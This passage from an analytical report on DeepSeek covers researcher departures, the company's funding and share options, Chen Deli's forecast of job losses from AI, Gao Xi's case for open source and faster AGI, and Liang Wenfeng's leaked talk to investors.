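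The news that the core team was intact was out of date within three months, when *DeepSeek-V4* put asterisks beside at least two of the 18, Guo and Zhang Haowei. Zhang was one of six engineers who built the software for R1's reinforcement learning. Zhang's departure received almost no attention, and 冯's list of moves leaves it out. The list also omits Ran Jun, Li Junlong, Huang Kezhao and Y.Q. Wang, who all have asterisks in the V4 report too. The press has mostly followed people who were already famous or who took prominent jobs.

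The V4 report marks 10 of its 269 research and engineering authors, or 3.7 percent, as having left. This is not DeepSeek's attrition rate, which would require the number of researchers at the start of a period and the number who left during it. The asterisks cover only people who worked on V4 and left before DeepSeek finished the list. Luo, who worked on earlier models, left too early to be listed. Hiring also lowers the percentage, even if no fewer people leave. DeepSeek lists interns as authors too, and an intern marked as gone may just have finished a placement.

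The Chinese technology publication Jiazi Guangnian compared 27 DeepSeek papers and found that 75 of 86 first-generation authors, or 87 percent, were still credited on V4. But V4's credits include people who have left the company. Guo, Wang Bingxuan and Ruan all signed the first-generation paper and appear on V4 with asterisks. If the 75 includes them, at most 72 of the 86, or 84 percent, were still at DeepSeek in April 2026.

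The losses look heavier among the most established people. Luo, Wang Bingxuan, Ruan and Guo were all in Zegart and Johnston's "Key Team" of 31, so at least 13 percent of that group had left by April. That is more than three times the share in the V4 report, though one more departure from such a small group would raise the figure by three percentage points.

People have continued to leave since then. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, from September, has asterisks beside the names of Lu Chengda and Chen Guanting, neither of whom had one in April. Lu was a core contributor to DeepSeekMath-V2, so Lu's departure was a real loss. 冯's statement that news of departures has been rare since the first funding round may well be true, but people can leave without it being reported.

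Judging by public reports, ByteDance's Seed has had a harder year for departures than DeepSeek. Huang Wenhao, who ran its model evaluation, left in the autumn, and 凤凰网 reported in *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，或转身创业* (2026) that several other leading researchers had left its language and vision teams in the previous 12 months. Some had already founded companies and raised money. 凤凰网 doesn't give the total number of departures or the size of the unit, so it is impossible to say whether Seed lost a larger share of its people than DeepSeek.

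DeepSeek differs more clearly in where its people go. 冯 found that almost none of its former staff had started companies, and that they had mostly moved to other companies or back to universities. In the same year, the former head of Alibaba's Qwen models and a prominent Tencent scientist both started companies. One explanation is that DeepSeek's flat structure gives few people the senior titles that impress investors. DeepSeek therefore faces fewer new competitors, but a researcher who joins ByteDance or Xiaomi may be a more dangerous rival than a founder, because they get far more computing power than most start-ups could offer.

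### Where the losses fall

DeepSeek's work on images has probably suffered most, since Ruan and Wei left within a few months of each other.

Among its reasoning researchers, DeepSeek lost Guo but kept Wang Peiyi, his equal partner on R1-Zero, until at least September. Shao Zhihong and Yang Dejian were also still there in September, and Song Junxiao, who proposed GRPO, was there when V4 came out in April.

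The mixture-of-experts work seems the least affected. Dai Damai and Deng Chengqi, the first two names on the DeepSeekMoE paper, were still at DeepSeek in September.

V4 can't show how well DeepSeek copes without the people who left, because many of them helped to build it. V4.1-Flash is a better test, since Guo, Wang Bingxuan, Ruan and Wei are all missing from its author list, but even that model builds on their earlier work. The growth in the Hoover Institution's author count suggests that the company is adding people much faster than it is known to be losing them. New recruits can make up the numbers fairly quickly, but it takes longer to replace someone who has worked on every model since the first and knows which ideas have already failed.

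### Why people may now be staying

The best-known departures came between November 2025 and April 2026, just before DeepSeek began to take outside money. Its first funding round ran from April to June, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the investors, according to Yicai and Fortune (2026). Talks on a second round began within weeks. By November, 冯 reported, that round had raised more than 100 billion yuan and was nearly finished. DeepSeek's valuation had passed 500 billion yuan.

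That matters to staff because DeepSeek now has an option plan. Public ownership records do not yet show an entity that holds shares for employees, but 冯 reports that important and long-serving staff have received substantial grants. At a valuation of 500 billion yuan, a 0.02 percent stake would be worth 100 million yuan before the cost of exercising the options, as much as LatePost's disputed estimate of Guo's annual pay. DeepSeek has not published the size of the grants or how long staff must stay to keep them.

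DeepSeek is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, possibly in 2027, and in September it hired Yan Wentao, a former partner at the investment firm Hillhouse, as chief financial officer. Options are worth more to employees once they can sell the shares, so anyone thinking of leaving now has a good reason to wait at least until the listing.

The funding may also discourage rivals from recruiting DeepSeek's staff. Liang told investors in the first half of 2026 that keeping the team stable was a core interest he could not compromise on. 冯 argues that DeepSeek's investors have little reason to hire its researchers away or help them start companies. Tencent's incentives changed when it bought a stake in DeepSeek, a few months after hiring Wang Bingxuan at the end of 2025. This restraint appears to be informal, however, and ByteDance, which hired Guo, is not among the investors that Yicai,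 Fortune or 冯 name.

The evidence that options are keeping people at DeepSeek rests mostly on when others left. The departures of early 2026 also came in the last months of work on V4, and some researchers may have planned to leave around the end of a large project anyway. ByteDance has made its own options more valuable to retain staff, but senior people have still left Seed. A better test will come after DeepSeek goes public, when its longest-serving researchers can sell their shares and no longer need to stay for the money.

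## What have DeepSeek's people said about AGI, jobs and society?

DeepSeek's researchers rarely speak in public. Two have done so at the World Internet Conference, which the Chinese government holds each year in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province. Chen Deli warned there in November 2025 that AI could eventually take over most human work. A year later Gao Xi, a research engineer, said DeepSeek wanted AGI to arrive sooner. Between these two appearances, someone leaked a transcript of a long private talk Liang Wenfeng gave to investors.

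### Chen Deli's warning

Chen spoke on 7 November 2025, on a panel of six Hangzhou companies known in China as the "six little dragons". The other five make robots, brain-computer interfaces, design software and video games. Their founders came in person, but Liang sent Chen in his place, according to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025). Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, moderated.

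Chen was asked about DeepSeek's global success and how its open-source approach would help AI to progress, according to the Reuters report carried by TechCentral. He answered with a forecast about work. The fullest English account is DIGITIMES's *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability*, which draws on the South China Morning Post and the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily. It divides the forecast into three periods, each with a role for technology companies.

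| Years from 2025 | What Chen expected | What he wanted technology companies to do |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | A "honeymoon period" in which people gain a great deal from working with AI | Act as "preachers" who keep the technology open and accessible |
| 5–10 | AI starts to replace some occupations | Act as "forewarners" who tell workers which jobs are likely to go, so that they can retrain |
| 10–20 | AI may replace most human work, which could make society unstable | Act as "protectors" of social order and human welfare |

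Reuters translated the last role as "defender". It also quoted Chen as "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about what it could do to society. He was worried about what would happen if the technology worked. He warned about AI replacing most human work, and suggested that the final measure of the AI revolution might be "whether it can replace most of the work done by humans".

He thought AI development was unlikely to slow down because "everyone is trying to profit from it", DIGITIMES reported. He didn't propose slowing it down. A month earlier, more than a hundred AI experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, had signed a letter calling for a pause in developing superintelligent systems.

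The reports differ on how much work would be left after 20 years. In the Reuters version, AI could take over "the rest of work", which sounds like all of it, while DIGITIMES has "most forms of human labor". "Most" is the safer reading because the Reuters quotation is a translation to which Reuters had to add words. RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025) prints the same text with square brackets around "humans perform" to show that Chen did not say those words, but TechCentral's copy omits the brackets.

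Some coverage also shortened Chen's timetable. Business Insider's headline was *DeepSeek researcher warns AI could wipe out jobs in 10 years* (2025), but the article gives 10 to 20 years. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference* opens with risks "over the next decade" and then quotes the longer timetable. On Chen's own dates, people would start to lose some jobs between about 2030 and 2035, and most work would be at risk only between 2035 and 2045.

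### Gao Xi's case for speed

Gao spoke at the same conference on 3 November 2026, on a panel about open-source AI that Wang Jian again moderated. Wang asked why companies give away what are often their best models. Gao answered that DeepSeek wants AGI to come sooner, according to *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来*, a report for China Youth Daily by 贾 (2026). Gao said that if AGI were more than ten years away, Gao would like it in one year, and if it were one year away, Gao would like it tomorrow.

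Gao described the real opponent as time, not any other AI company. In Gao's view, a company that keeps its methods secret may stay ahead for a while, but everyone else waits longer for benefits such as medical breakthroughs. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026) quotes Gao's prediction that "when AGI arrives, you won't care which firm develops it". Gao therefore thinks a developer who finds a cheaper way to train a model should publish it at once so others can test and build on it. Two weeks earlier, DeepSeek had released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models for large numbers of users.

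张 (2026) reports in *高熙：人工智能的竞赛中，真正的对手是时间* that Gao called open source a selfless act with a selfish motive, since DeepSeek gains when others improve on its work.

Wang's second question was about safety. Gao accepted that open models carry risks but said that closed ones do too, since people can misuse either kind and AI creates risks of its own. That is true, but it doesn't settle how much risk a company adds by publishing the weights. Another panellist, Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, said more specifically that a company can't recall or repair an open model once people have downloaded it, and that anyone with the weights can try to remove its safeguards. Gao's reported remarks address neither problem. Liu still favoured openness, partly because it allows more researchers to study a model's safety.

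Gao and Chen both wanted the technology to be open, and Chen never asked for AGI to come later, so they do not directly contradict each other. Gao was explaining why DeepSeek publishes its work, while Chen was describing what might happen to workers afterwards. Wang's third question was about AI's effect on people's lives, but 贾 reports only the other panellists' answers, so Gao's views on jobs are unknown.

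Their positions are still hard to combine in practice. Chen's plan depends on having several years in which companies can warn people and workers can retrain. If AGI arrived within a year, as Gao would like, there would be almost no time for either. Gao's argument includes the harm from waiting for new medicines but leaves out the harm from having less time to adjust.

### Liang Wenfeng's talk to investors

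Liang spoke to prospective investors online on 20 May 2026, during DeepSeek's first funding round. The talk and questions lasted three hours and 44 minutes. A transcript spread on Chinese social media in July, but DeepSeek has not confirmed it.

虎嗅网 published *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) with a warning that speech-recognition software had produced the text and an AI had tidied it up. The speakers were not labelled and 虎嗅网 had not heard the recording, so names and numbers could be wrong. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), an investor asks about a coding agent catching up with the "MILES/office level". The translators took "MILES" for a DeepSeek training system, but the investor more likely meant Mythos and Opus, two of Anthropic's models.

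The main points of the meeting record are better supported than its exact wording. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institution that invested in DeepSeek said the meeting took place in May and the record was genuine. Two days after the meeting, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors he would put open-source AGI research ahead of commercial business. Fan and Li (2026) write in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg could not verify the transcript, but its reporters had separately heard of a similar pledge. Their sources also said that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round that month partly because Liang was annoyed by the online reports.

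In the transcript, Liang compares the development of AI to a staircase with five steps:

1. **Chain of thought**, the step for 2025. A model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as R1 does.
2. **Agents**, the step for 2026. Liang gave coding agents the highest priority.
3. **Continual learning.** A model keeps learning from experience after its training has finished.
4. **Self-improvement.** A model can do everything people can do, including the research needed to build its own successor.
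5. **Embodied intelligence.** Robots bring AI into the physical world, where they can do housework and look after old people.

The third step matters most for jobs. People learn as they work, whereas today's models need someone to supply all the relevant background for each task. Liang reportedly concluded that this is why AI cannot yet replace employees. The remark is one of 52 quotations from the meeting in 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), which warns that some wording may differ from the original. When an investor asked when the breakthrough would come, Liang gave no date. He said that researchers everywhere were working on the problem and that nobody had yet found a method that worked.

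Liang also said he would tackle continual learning before general intelligence because a model that could learn for itself would make the rest of the work much easier. Building general intelligence by hand takes enormous amounts of labelled data (examples that people have checked or annotated), and he said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on labelling. He also wanted DeepSeek's next model to be useful first to the company's own researchers, so that they could build its successor faster.

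The transcript is less clear about how sudden the change would be. In the talk, Liang says continual learning may lead to a "singularity", when models start to improve themselves. When later asked whether AGI would arrive gradually, he says there is no critical point, but that progress could become non-linear as AI speeds up AI research. 凤凰网's version has "gradual singularity", which fits both statements. He probably meant that progress would accelerate without a single turning point.

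When Luo Fuli, who now leads Xiaomi's MiMo team, announced her new job on 12 November 2025, she wrote that intelligence would eventually move from language to the physical world, and that her new team was working towards its own idea of AGI. Xiaomi makes cars and household appliances, so it has more reason than DeepSeek to work on AI for the physical world early. Liang puts robots last and expects self-improving AI to help build them.

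### What Liang means by restraint

Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, reported for the South China Morning Post that the idea Liang returned to most often was "restraint". He reportedly told investors that AI might one day account for about a tenth of the economy, and that any company that tried to keep that much for itself would meet so much resistance that it would fail. By this reasoning, a company that settles for a small share has a better chance of reaching AGI.

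DeepSeek prices access to its models so that the hardware pays for itself in about ten months. Liang said that doubling the price would hardly reduce use, so DeepSeek could earn nearly twice as much. He also said that other companies couldn't run the same models cheaply enough to undercut DeepSeek, so giving away the weights did not hurt its income. When someone at the meeting objected that the profit was too high, Liang agreed that there was room to cut prices further.

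He said the company would keep its strongest models open too, although The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports this only as likely. According to Li, DeepSeek also plans to use the same models internally that it releases. It may find this hard to keep up if its models start to speed up its research, because each release would give competitors the same advantage.

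Liang's restraint about profits and side projects does not extend to the power of the models or the speed of the research. He said DeepSeek would spare no effort to find out how far larger models could go, and that only a shortage of computing power was holding it back. He estimated that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, roughly ten times as many as the largest Chinese ones.

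ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that the dangers of AGI never come up in the four-hour fundraising meeting. Such a meeting is an unlikely place to dwell on them, and an AI-edited transcript may have gaps. But Liang did discuss hallucinations, the false statements that models make, which he called a product problem and not a priority. He also described a future in which AI could do everything people can, apparently without discussing how people would then earn a living. ChinaTalk adds that Liang doesn't sound like someone racing against time, which is quite different from how Gao spoke in Wuzhen.

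### Can technology companies do what Chen asked?

The duties Chen described sound reasonable, but in the published accounts he doesn't say how they would be carried out, who would decide which occupations are in danger, who would pay for retraining or what a "protector" would do for someone who could not find work. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company with a few hundred employees, doesn't have the taxes, welfare systems and labour laws that governments use for these purposes. TechRadar's *An AI executive's dire warnings about the future are chilling* called Chen's solution worse than the problem.

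DeepSeek would find it particularly difficult to warn people about work being replaced by AI because it publishes its weights. It has no direct way of knowing which employers run its models on their own computers or what work the models have replaced. It can publish general forecasts, but a company that sells AI only through its own servers could base its warnings on how customers use its models.

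There is also a conflict of interest, because DeepSeek is building the technology Chen warned about. A company that names the occupations its products will replace may frighten the public, but it may also attract employers who want to cut their wage bills. Chen may well be right that nobody will slow down because everyone wants to profit. But every AI company can use that argument to justify continuing, and they make it true by all doing so.

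Liang's low prices and open models come closest to a practical policy in these remarks. They spread the benefits of AI to people who use it, including small companies that could not afford expensive models. They would do much less for someone who had lost a job to AI and needed an income. Cheap models could also cause job losses sooner, because an employer saves more by replacing a worker when the AI costs less.

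### How to test Chen's forecast

Job figures for 2026 can't show whether Chen was right, because he expected the first losses from about 2030. A normal job market in 2026 would be consistent with his forecast. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, his timetable would have been too slow, but a fall in hiring alone would not show that. Employers also hire less when interest rates are high or when they have recently hired too many people.

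Better evidence for Chen's forecast would be a lasting fall in the share of adults with jobs in several countries, with the largest losses in the occupations where AI does the most work. It is difficult to prove him wrong before 2045 because he said only that this could happen within 20 years.

Progress on continual learning may be a more useful sign in the meantime. If Liang is right that AI can't yet replace employees because it lacks this ability, a model that learned a job over several months, as a new recruit does, would make Chen's later dates much more plausible. Employers may keep using AI mainly for separate tasks if researchers still have no working method in the early 2030s.

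### Were they speaking for DeepSeek?

Chen's personal website carries the notice "All opinions are my own", yet it lists him as a "public spokesperson" at the 2025 conference. Liang had sent him to represent DeepSeek on stage, but that doesn't mean Liang had approved the forecast. The website also has the tag "AGIforEveryone", which fits the first of the roles Chen described.

The setting probably affected what both speakers said. In 2026 the organisers put "open source" at the centre of the conference's official theme for the first time, and an official from China's internet regulator said that the country should encourage it, according to 新华网's *乌镇峰会“开源” 传递哪些声音* (2026). Gao's praise of open source was therefore what the hosts wanted to hear. Chen's warning, by contrast, touched on a subject Beijing had spent years trying to bury, Thorbecke (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*,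 a Bloomberg column. That makes it more likely that Chen meant what he said, although the government evidently let a DeepSeek researcher return to the main stage a year later.

Liang's talk to investors is the best guide to DeepSeek's position, since he runs the company and did not expect the public to hear him. Although he had a different audience to please, he said much the same about openness and AGI as Gao later told the conference. The published extracts of his talk contain nothing like Chen's warning about jobs.
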